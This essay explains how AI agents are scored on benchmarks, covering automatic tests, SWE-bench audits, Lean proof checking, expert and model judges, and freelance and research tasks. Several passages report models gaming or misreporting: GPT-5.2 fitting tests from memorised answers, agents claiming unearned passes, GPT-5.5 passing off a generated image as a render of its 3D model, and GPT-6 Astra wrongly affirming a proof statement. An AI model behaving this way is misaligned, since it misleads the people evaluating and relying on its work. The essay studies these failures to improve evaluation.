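The expense claim is fairly easy to stage because the rules are in a document and the evidence is in files. But much of what the university finance manager in Toner's example knows isn't written down. About 90% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned unfamiliar software from tutorials and manuals. Yuan and colleagues found that interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use on a large scale. People who filled in questionnaires rarely answered the follow-up questions needed to recover missing context. The finished tasks therefore tend to cover what a diligent outsider can learn about a job.

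Other people are also difficult to include in a test. In OSWorld 2.0, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, plays the user and answers only from facts the researchers gave it. In one task, an application includes a financial certificate for $12,000, which is too little. A good agent notices the shortfall, asks the user, receives a certificate for $18,000 and submits the application. Human checkers approved all the model's replies that they reviewed, which covered 20 situations for each of 20 tasks. This setup can test whether an agent knows when to ask, but not whether it could get the certificate from a busy relative who didn't answer messages.

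Tests of physical work often score a file instead of the work itself. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent had to recreate a metal support bracket from an engineering drawing. The scorer compared the agent's three-dimensional model with a hidden reference, and the agent scored 0.35, largely because it got the main cylinder and some slots wrong. Since nobody makes the bracket, even a perfect score would not show whether a workshop could produce it or whether it would hold the weight.

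When a mistake would do real harm, evaluators can give the agent something harmless to mishandle. Yuan and colleagues put a fake secret key in a software project and checked whether agents exposed it when publishing the code. They report such side effects separately, because an agent can leak the key and still complete the visible task. Evaluators can build a closed network to test for cyberattacks, and can test for dangerous biology with written questions or, at much greater expense, laboratory work with harmless materials.

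An evaluator can check some of what a substitute leaves out by trying the agent on a small amount of real work under supervision. For instance, the agent could prepare twenty expense claims, with an employee checking each one before it is submitted. Checking them would take the employee longer than running a program on a copy of the expenses system, but the receipts, the rules and the occasional unanswered email would all be real.

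## Scoring with automatic checks

Benchmark developers like to score with programs because a program applies the same rule to every attempt and costs almost nothing to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, language models judge fewer than 7% of the workflows and scripts grade the rest. The common kinds of automatic scorer, roughly from weakest to strongest, are string matches, answer keys, unit tests, simulators and formal proof checkers.

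### What a pass establishes

A string match checks only whether particular characters appear in the model's reply. If the right answer is 119,262, a scorer that searches for "119262" will accept "The answer is definitely not 119262". This check is enough if the instructions force every reply into a fixed format, such as a single letter, though a model that picks at random among four letters will pass a quarter of the time.

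With an answer key, the scorer checks whether the model's answer has the same value as the recorded one, even if it is written differently. If the key is correct, a pass shows that the final answer is correct, but not that the model reached it by valid reasoning. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Answer keys are also of little use when the answer is a whole argument. OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof that each required a complete proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

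Sediqin and colleagues at Centific looked for passes that agents hadn't earned. Using five agent set-ups and 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, they traced the numbers in each passing answer to a command's output, the input files, or the agent's own typing. Every model had some passes with no traceable computation behind them. The researchers also reran the benchmark's grader, compared the agent's closing report with the result, and repeated each task five times. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. The other 65 weren't necessarily wrong, because a pass also failed the audit if the grader couldn't run offline or if the task's result changed between runs. Results changed between runs on 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model.

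Unit tests run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with what the test writer expected. A pass shows that the code behaves as expected on those inputs. SWE-bench, the benchmark of software repairs, uses two sets of tests for each task. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other should pass before and after the repair, to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

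A simulator calculates what would happen if someone used the model's output. For the metal bracket in OSWorld 2.0, a simulator could calculate how far the bracket would bend under a load of 50 kilograms. A pass would show that the bracket holds under the simulated loads, if the simulator's physics is accurate and the workshop makes the part without flaws. A simulator can cover far more situations than a person could write tests for, but a crude one may be less reliable than a few well-chosen tests.

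A formal proof checker works on mathematics written in an exact programming language, of which Lean is now the best known. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. A pass shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many. However, Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a collection of Lean files can compile even if its central theorem depends on a "sorry" elsewhere, so an evaluator has to search for these gaps, and for any extra axioms, before counting a pass.

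### How scoring errors change the measured rate

A scorer can make two kinds of error: it can reject a right solution or accept a wrong one. Let p be the share of a system's solutions that are right, a the share of right solutions that the scorer accepts, and b the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The measured success rate is then

m = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose half of a system's solutions are right, and the scorer accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The measured rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. This is only 5 points above the true rate, because the two kinds of error partly cancel, but the scorer has misjudged 15% of the solutions. A perfect system would score 90%.

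Anyone who knows a, the share of correct solutions that pass, and b, the share of wrong solutions that pass, can calculate the true success rate p from the measured pass rate m as p = (m − b)/(a − b). But a and b can differ between systems. If another system is right only 45% of the time, but 90% of its correct solutions and half of its wrong ones pass, its measured pass rate is 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 68%, and it appears well ahead of the first.

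As long as *a* is larger than *b*, the measured rate can't be higher than *a*. Suppose that *a* is estimated at 90% and a system scores 96% on 500 tasks. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The estimate of *a* may be too low, but it is more likely that the system has fitted its solutions to the tests. They have arbitrary features that the tests require, such as a particular function name, which somebody working only from the task description would have no reason to choose.

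It is hard to estimate how often automatic tests reject correct solutions. Running the human reference solutions through the scorer doesn't help in SWE-bench, because those solutions come from the same code change as the tests and always pass. Instead, experts have to read the solutions that failed and judge which were correct.

### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI has done audits like this on two versions of SWE-bench. The benchmark's tasks come from problems users reported in open-source software. The model gets the report and the code but not the tests. In 2024, OpenAI hired engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

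OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, covers the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138:

- 35.5% had tests that required details of implementation that the description didn't mention.
- 18.8% had tests for extra functions that the description didn't ask for.
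- 5.1% had other problems.

One of the tasks is to change a tool that draws diagrams of code so that it reads Python's type hints. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a programmer who solved the problem with a function called read_hints would fail. In another task, the description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but the original repair fixed three, and the tests check all three.

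The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model often failed, which are more likely to have flawed tests. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full 500. If no honest solution could pass any of those 82, the highest possible honest score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed. Selecting tasks this way also made the audit much better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, since a model tends to pass tasks with lenient tests.

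OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had probably fitted the tests. It solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the software had gained this parameter around version 4.1, so its training data probably included the answer.

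OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 it audited this benchmark too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined the flagged tasks, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

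Some of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro have tests that are too easy to pass, and these don't lower the ceiling on scores. The engineers gave this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents' review in 4.1%. Leaving those tasks out of the broken total raises the ceiling from 70% to roughly 75–77%, which is still below the best score of 80.3%. Some models must therefore have passed tasks that reviewers considered unfair, by guessing well, by remembering the original code, or because the reviewers were too severe. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable, which would put the ceiling between 76% and 85%.

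### What maintainers made of passing code

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of whether maintainers, the people who run software projects, would accept code that had passed automatic checks. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers weren't told which changes were by AI. They could accept a change or ask for revisions, and had to give a reason.

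Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own past decisions. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%, meaning it did half as well as the human patches.

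For example, if 60 of a model's 100 attempts pass the tests and the maintainers accept 25 of those, the adjusted acceptance rate is 25/0.68, or about 37%, which is 23 points below the automatic score. METR found an average gap of 24 points (standard error 2.7), or 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

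Maintainers' reasons for rejecting code included poor style, breaking other parts of the software, and failing to fix the reported problem. Only the last two are clearly errors by the scorer. A maintainer who rejects working code for being long-winded is applying a standard that the tests were not designed to measure. The value of b in the error formula therefore depends on whether "right" means that the code works or that maintainers would accept it.

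METR does not conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. A human developer would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the change, but the agents had only one attempt. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems. The conditions were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers were reviewing old issues without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches.

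METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers look at 31 failing changes across 27 tasks, and they found a valid change in only one task. This result may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that about 16% of the benchmark has seriously flawed tests, because METR's 31 changes were not a random sample and a maintainer can reject a change that works.

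### What tests can't establish in principle

Careful reviewers could repair many of these tests. But even a perfectly fair set of tests covers a finite number of inputs, and most programs accept far more. Suppose a model has to write a program that identifies leap years, and the tests check 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that counts every multiple of 4 as a leap year passes all three but gets 1900 wrong, since century years are leap years only if they are multiples of 400. Adding 1900 would catch this error, but for any finite list of tests, there is a program that passes them all and is wrong on every other input. Testing every input is rarely practical. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

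Random testing can still provide useful evidence. If a program passes on all n inputs drawn at random, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/n. After 3,000 passes, that limit is about one failure in 1,000 inputs. This is much less useful if an attacker can choose the input, or if a rare failure would do great harm.

Reading the program's code instead of running it doesn't solve the problem in general. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, says that for any non-trivial property of programs' behaviour, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Behaviour here means which output, if any, a program gives for each input, and a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

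The proof relies on an earlier result by Alan Turing, that no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. Suppose someone had a procedure for recognising correct leap-year programs. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, she could write a program Q that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then applies the correct leap-year rule. If P stops, Q is a correct leap-year program. If P runs forever, Q never gives an answer, so it is not correct. She could therefore find out whether P stops by using the procedure on Q, which would contradict Turing's result.

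Neither result prevents people from proving that a particular program is correct. For instance, if the code of a leap-year program uses only the remainder after dividing the year by 400, its answers repeat every 400 years, so checking 400 consecutive years is enough to prove it correct for every year. Researchers have proved much larger programs correct, including seL4 (the core of an operating system) and CompCert (a compiler for the programming language C).

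A developer could also require a model to submit a proof that its program meets an exact specification, and verify the proof with a proof checker. But somebody has to write that specification and make sure it matches what they meant.

### What a Lean proof settles

Mathematicians now face this problem on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that roughly 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

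Lean is very good at catching slips that human referees miss. The day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A complete Lean proof can't depend on a wrong sign, but the accompanying text can still contain one.

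But the kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims that a certain kind of geometric object exists and is two-dimensional. The Lean statement omits the dimension, so the proof establishes only that such an object exists in some dimension. OpenAI's notes acknowledge the omission, and Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, traced it through the definitions the statement depends on. When they gave GPT-6 Astra access to the whole project, it wrongly reported that the formal statement matched the claim.

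A mismatch can also leave a theorem almost empty. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical theorem about a sequence of random quantities, which can be pictured as winnings from a series of fair bets. Given everything known before a bet, its expected winnings should be zero. An early Lean version mistakenly also required the winnings to be known before the bet. Winnings that are already known equal their expected value, so they had to be zero. The Lean proof was valid, but the theorem applied only to bets that never paid anything.

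It isn't clear how common such mismatches are. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 research papers into Lean, and every project compiled with no "sorry". Experts judged 473 of 494 items faithful to the papers, an error rate of about 4%, but a single wrong definition can spoil every theorem that uses it. Shen and colleagues inspected 201 of the main results in OpenAI's release, but they compared them mostly with comments in the Lean files, so they don't give an error rate for the manuscripts. Models can help with the checking. The best model that Qiu and colleagues tested agreed with the reference verdicts in 82.7% of 197 cases, though GPT-6 Astra had supplied most of those verdicts and a person had reviewed only its uncertain ones.

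Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked Astra to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A reader who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

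The same paper finds mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's separate work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One bound in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument still have to check it themselves.

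Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, a harder problem than deciding whether programs stop. As with Rice's theorem, this rules out a procedure that works for every text but doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking one translation. Lean can greatly reduce how much the mathematician has to check. For the theorem about the two-dimensional object, Shen and colleagues' software picked out 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations as the ones that determine what the statement means, so a reviewer who trusts the kernel can skip nearly all the others.

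The manuscripts without Lean proofs need a full reading. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the share of main results with Lean proofs was still about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

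## Scoring open-ended work by judgement

A task such as writing "a good history of the town" is open-ended. Many different outputs would be acceptable, there is no answer key, and the marker may think of some criteria only after seeing the work. The marker therefore has nothing as definite to look for as an error in a proof, which is what a mathematician looks for when reading one of OpenAI's manuscripts.

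For example, one freelance client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive render, but made it with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows this image beside GPT-5.5's 3D model, which was crude and malformed. A client could write a page of requirements for this job without thinking to say that the render must be made from the 3D model.

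Evaluators have four main ways to score open-ended work: expert marking, blind comparison of two pieces of work, rubrics, and judgement by an AI model.

### Marking by experts

An expert can read the instructions, examine the work and judge it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on 240 projects, most of them real jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work of the professional who did the job. Evaluators decide whether the AI's version satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

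A verdict took 11.4 minutes on average, so three evaluators need about 137 hours in total to assess one AI system on all 240 projects. They can often stop early, for instance when a video lasts 8 seconds and the client ordered 8 minutes.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they would pick out the same successes, because nearly all projects failed. The best system at launch passed only 2.5% of them. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would still agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues audited every success to check for projects that had been wrongly accepted, and they expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

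Peer review is a harder test, because reviewers accept a larger share of the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Both figures hold if each committee accepts 25 papers in 100 and only 12 or 13 are accepted by both. Committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions, so the actual 75% is only slightly better than chance.

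Knowing who produced the work can also influence an expert's mark. Blind comparison tries to prevent this by removing the names.

### Blind pairwise comparison

Markers may find it easier to say which of two drafts is better than to give each a mark out of ten. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, uses such comparisons. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. In one task, the supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn field reports into a report on an insurance claim. For the 220 public tasks, another expert in the occupation sees the request and files, then ranks unlabelled pieces of work by people and models.

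Expert grading is expensive. An expert took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, which costs about $86 at median wages. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000, though experts probably worked faster when they graded the same task again.

Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't, so graders who chose among win, tie and loss at random would score 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts a set of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred the model's work.

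Removing the names doesn't fully hide who did the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders may also give too much weight to appearance. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that outsiders don't know what OpenAI did to make graders think like a paying customer instead of judging by superficial features.

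Evaluators who want to rank many systems can combine the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Evaluators usually report them on the scale used for chess ratings, R = 400 log₁₀ π, which turns the formula into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

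On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. The Remote Labor Index uses this scale to compare AI systems. At launch, the agent Manus had a rating of 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 411, so Manus's chance of winning a comparison against Gemini was 1 / (1 + 10^(−98/400)), or about 64%.

A single rating can't capture everything about a system's performance. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings will fit the results. The Remote Labor Index sets the rating of human professionals at 1,000. On that scale, Manus's rating implies a 5.6% chance of beating them, but evaluators passed only 2.5% of its projects. Ranking AI systems only against each other also doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. For example, the best of five models at writing town histories might still write nothing the council could publish.

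Evaluators find close comparisons hard. When they compared two AI systems' versions of a Remote Labor Index project, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They contradicted each other outright only 5.9% of the time.

### Rubrics

With a rubric, the judge scores each criterion separately. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and cₖ is 1 when the work meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

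score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A rubric for the town history might give three points for explaining the mill closures, two for citing the council's records and one for mentioning the railway station. A history that left out only the station would score 5/6, or 83%.

Writing the rubric accounts for most of the expense, and a model can then apply it cheaply to any number of attempts. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, uses this method. Brand and Burnham consider it reasonable there because the rubrics consist of fairly objective facts. The best model scored 30% in February 2026.

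A rubric doesn't guarantee that markers will agree. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gave three AI models the rubrics for GDPval tasks and asked them to compare a model's work with an expert's. Any two of them agreed only 72% to 77% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tried scoring freelance projects with detailed rubrics and found that work could meet every item yet fall short of professional standards, especially in design. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone and renders in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 produced a far better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were rounded in a way the Center for AI Safety calls low-effort. The ring might still have earned full marks on a rubric drawn from the brief. Evaluators could add a line about prongs, but the next ring may have a different fault that the revised rubric doesn't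 cover.

### Model judges

A model judge reads the instructions and the work, often with a rubric or a reference, and gives a verdict. It is much faster and cheaper than an expert. OpenAI's experimental grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Random verdicts would agree with experts 56% of the time, so the grader closes about two-thirds of the gap between chance and expert agreement. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, including some that needed internet access or software the grader couldn't run.

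The grader agreed less with experts when it judged work by strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own output. To reduce this risk, evaluators can use a judge from another company. They can also vary which piece of work comes first, as *Joules-to-GDP* does, so that a preference for one position cancels out.

The Center for AI Safety tested whether an automated judge could replace human evaluators on the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened both versions of a project in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set its threshold so that it passed about 3% of four earlier systems' projects, as human evaluators had. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

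The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It can therefore help show which of two models is better, but not how much freelance work either can do. According to the Center, the judge errs because it has the same trouble operating professional software as the models it judges. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom render, for example, it would have had to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry. A threshold set using crude failures may also be too low for newer models, whose failures look more polished.

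Confident wording can also mislead judges. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study that tested whether model judges could spot agents' false claims of success. Given one true claim and one false one, even the best set-up would identify the false one at most about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In their own audit, Sediqin and colleagues let a model's label affect a verdict only if it won at least two of three votes. If each vote were independently right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 78% of the time. But a model tends to repeat its errors from one vote to the next, so voting would probably not have corrected the inflated scores on freelance work.

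### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ

The two benchmarks gave very different impressions of AI's ability to do paid work.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them | Mostly completed freelance jobs |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| AI succeeds if | An expert prefers its work or calls a tie | It matches the professional's work and a client would accept it |
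| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of output. Models are better at text than at video or 3D design, and they often had to do design work without the usual software. Photoshop, for instance, doesn't run on the Linux desktop that some of them used. The standards probably matter less, because both benchmarks compare the AI's work with a professional's. Project length doesn't seem to explain the gap, since models did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer.

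Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly, with Fable 5 reaching 15.8%. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) gave the figure as 16.1%. Part of the rise may come from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little relevant software, while newer ones have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the first of these improvements.

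GDPval's 74% came from expert graders. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, was still running GDPval tasks on new models such as GPT-6 Astra. Its version uses a model as the judge and leaves out the human work, so it ranks models but does not measure how often they match professionals.

Neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI can do. Both benchmarks supply complete instructions, and when OpenAI cut its prompts to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index also excludes jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

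Work that loses on GDPval can still be useful. When experts graded how serious GPT-5's losses were, they most often judged its work acceptable but worse than the human's. They called about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Both kinds of loss lower the win rate by the same amount.

### Research

Research is even harder to score, because a good result is one that nobody has published yet. Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, then ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

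The evaluation used two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data no longer resembles what a tabular model is built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering, which included running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented machines. The authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

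The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests and wrote up narrower results. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues repeated this experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw similar failures.

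Two case studies show very little about how often agents would succeed. Even if agents could write an acceptable paper on 78% of such questions, they would fail on both about 5% of the time, so the two rejections rule out only success rates above 78% at the usual 95% level. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own solutions in mind, and they had no human-written papers mixed in. The same problems recurred across runs in the agents' logs, which is some evidence about why the agents failed, but Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or something else. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near.

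*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had a much larger sample because a program did the scoring. It tested seven models on 36 research tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics processors, with three attempts per task. The 756 runs cost about $100,000 in model use. Each task starts from a working but deliberately poor solution, and the program scores improvements from 0 to 1 by comparing them with that starting point and an expert's solution. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on average score but only 0.122 apart on the best of three attempts, so weaker models could often find good solutions but did so less reliably.

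Li and colleagues then had model judges assess the best solution from each model on each task, and the judges counted only 3 of 252 as new methods. The result shows that a high score on a measurable research task can come from recombining known techniques. It doesn't show that the agents couldn't find new methods, because the scoring program rewarded improvement by any route and so gave them no particular reason to look for any. The novelty verdicts are also subject to the weaknesses that model judges showed elsewhere.

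Even excellent reviewers can't always tell what an idea is worth when they first see it. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents move, but most geologists accepted this only in the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor. A panel in 1912 could have assessed his reasoning, but nobody had yet collected the decisive evidence. The worth of an idea also depends on what other people later build on it. Evaluators can use early signs, such as review scores or citations after two years, and can check how well these predicted the later importance of old papers. It will take years to find out whether they work equally well for papers written by AI.

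### Can rubrics and model judges score nearly everything?

One side of this debate holds that a capable model can score almost any work once somebody writes down what matters. The GDPval grader supports this view, and so do the AI reviews in the shadow evaluations. Those reviews found many of the flaws the human experts found, including hand-picked test cases and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision.

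Others argue that such methods score what is easy to put into words. The AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated every flaw alike, adding caveats where they needed a new approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything, because both papers were bad. A fair test would include papers that experts had accepted.

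The evidence supports the first view for facts, calculations and rough rankings. The sceptics have the better case on standards that experts apply but haven't written down. That case may weaken somewhat, since each new failure, such as the fake render, can become a criterion for the next test.

### When experts disagree

If experts disagree, no scorer can agree with all of them. Suppose, ignoring ties, that on every task 82% of experts prefer one of two pieces of work and 18% prefer the other. Two experts picked at random then agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²), close to the agreement rate of about 71% on GDPval. A scorer that always chose the piece the majority preferred would agree with a random expert 82% of the time, more often than the experts agree with one another.

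If experts are instead unanimous on 42% of tasks and evenly split on the rest, two of them still agree 71% of the time, but the best possible scorer also reaches only 71%. The upper bound on a grader's agreement with individual experts on GDPval therefore lies between 71% and 82%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across tasks. A reported agreement of 95% on such tasks would most likely be an error.

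Adding experts helps if the disagreement comes from haste or oversight, but not if the experts have different readers in mind. In that case the evaluator has to specify who the work is for, which the "reasonable client" instruction partly does, or report the split instead of a single verdict.

### When the work is beyond the judge

A judge may also lack the skill or time to assess the work at all. Kim suggests that a problem whose solution is hard to check can often be divided into parts that are easier to check. For the bathroom project, one person could inspect the 3D model, another could check the measurements, and a third could confirm that the render came from the model. But somebody has to think of the third check, and the work as a whole can still be flawed even if each part is sound. For example, a town history can have every date and quotation right and still be wrong about why the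 mills closed.

Another reply is to help the judge, such as with a critique of the work or the results of running its code. Kim notes that a critique can't add information about whether a solution is correct beyond what the problem and solution already contain. It can still save a judge with limited time from working everything out. A reference, such as an expert's own proof, can go further by supplying something the judge wouldn't know how to produce.

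A critic that can't operate 3D software will also miss the fake render, and one that lists many minor complaints may distract the judge from the serious one. Evaluators can measure how much a critic helps by planting flaws in good work and counting how many the judges find with and without assistance, but this works only for flaws that somebody already knows how to make.

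## Tasks that take days or longer

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals 29 hours on average, and many jobs take weeks. To test an agent on such work, somebody has to build the task, find out how long it takes people, and pay for the agent's attempts. The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, the nonprofit that asked maintainers to review AI-written code in its study.

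### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method and lists results. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear criteria that a program can check.

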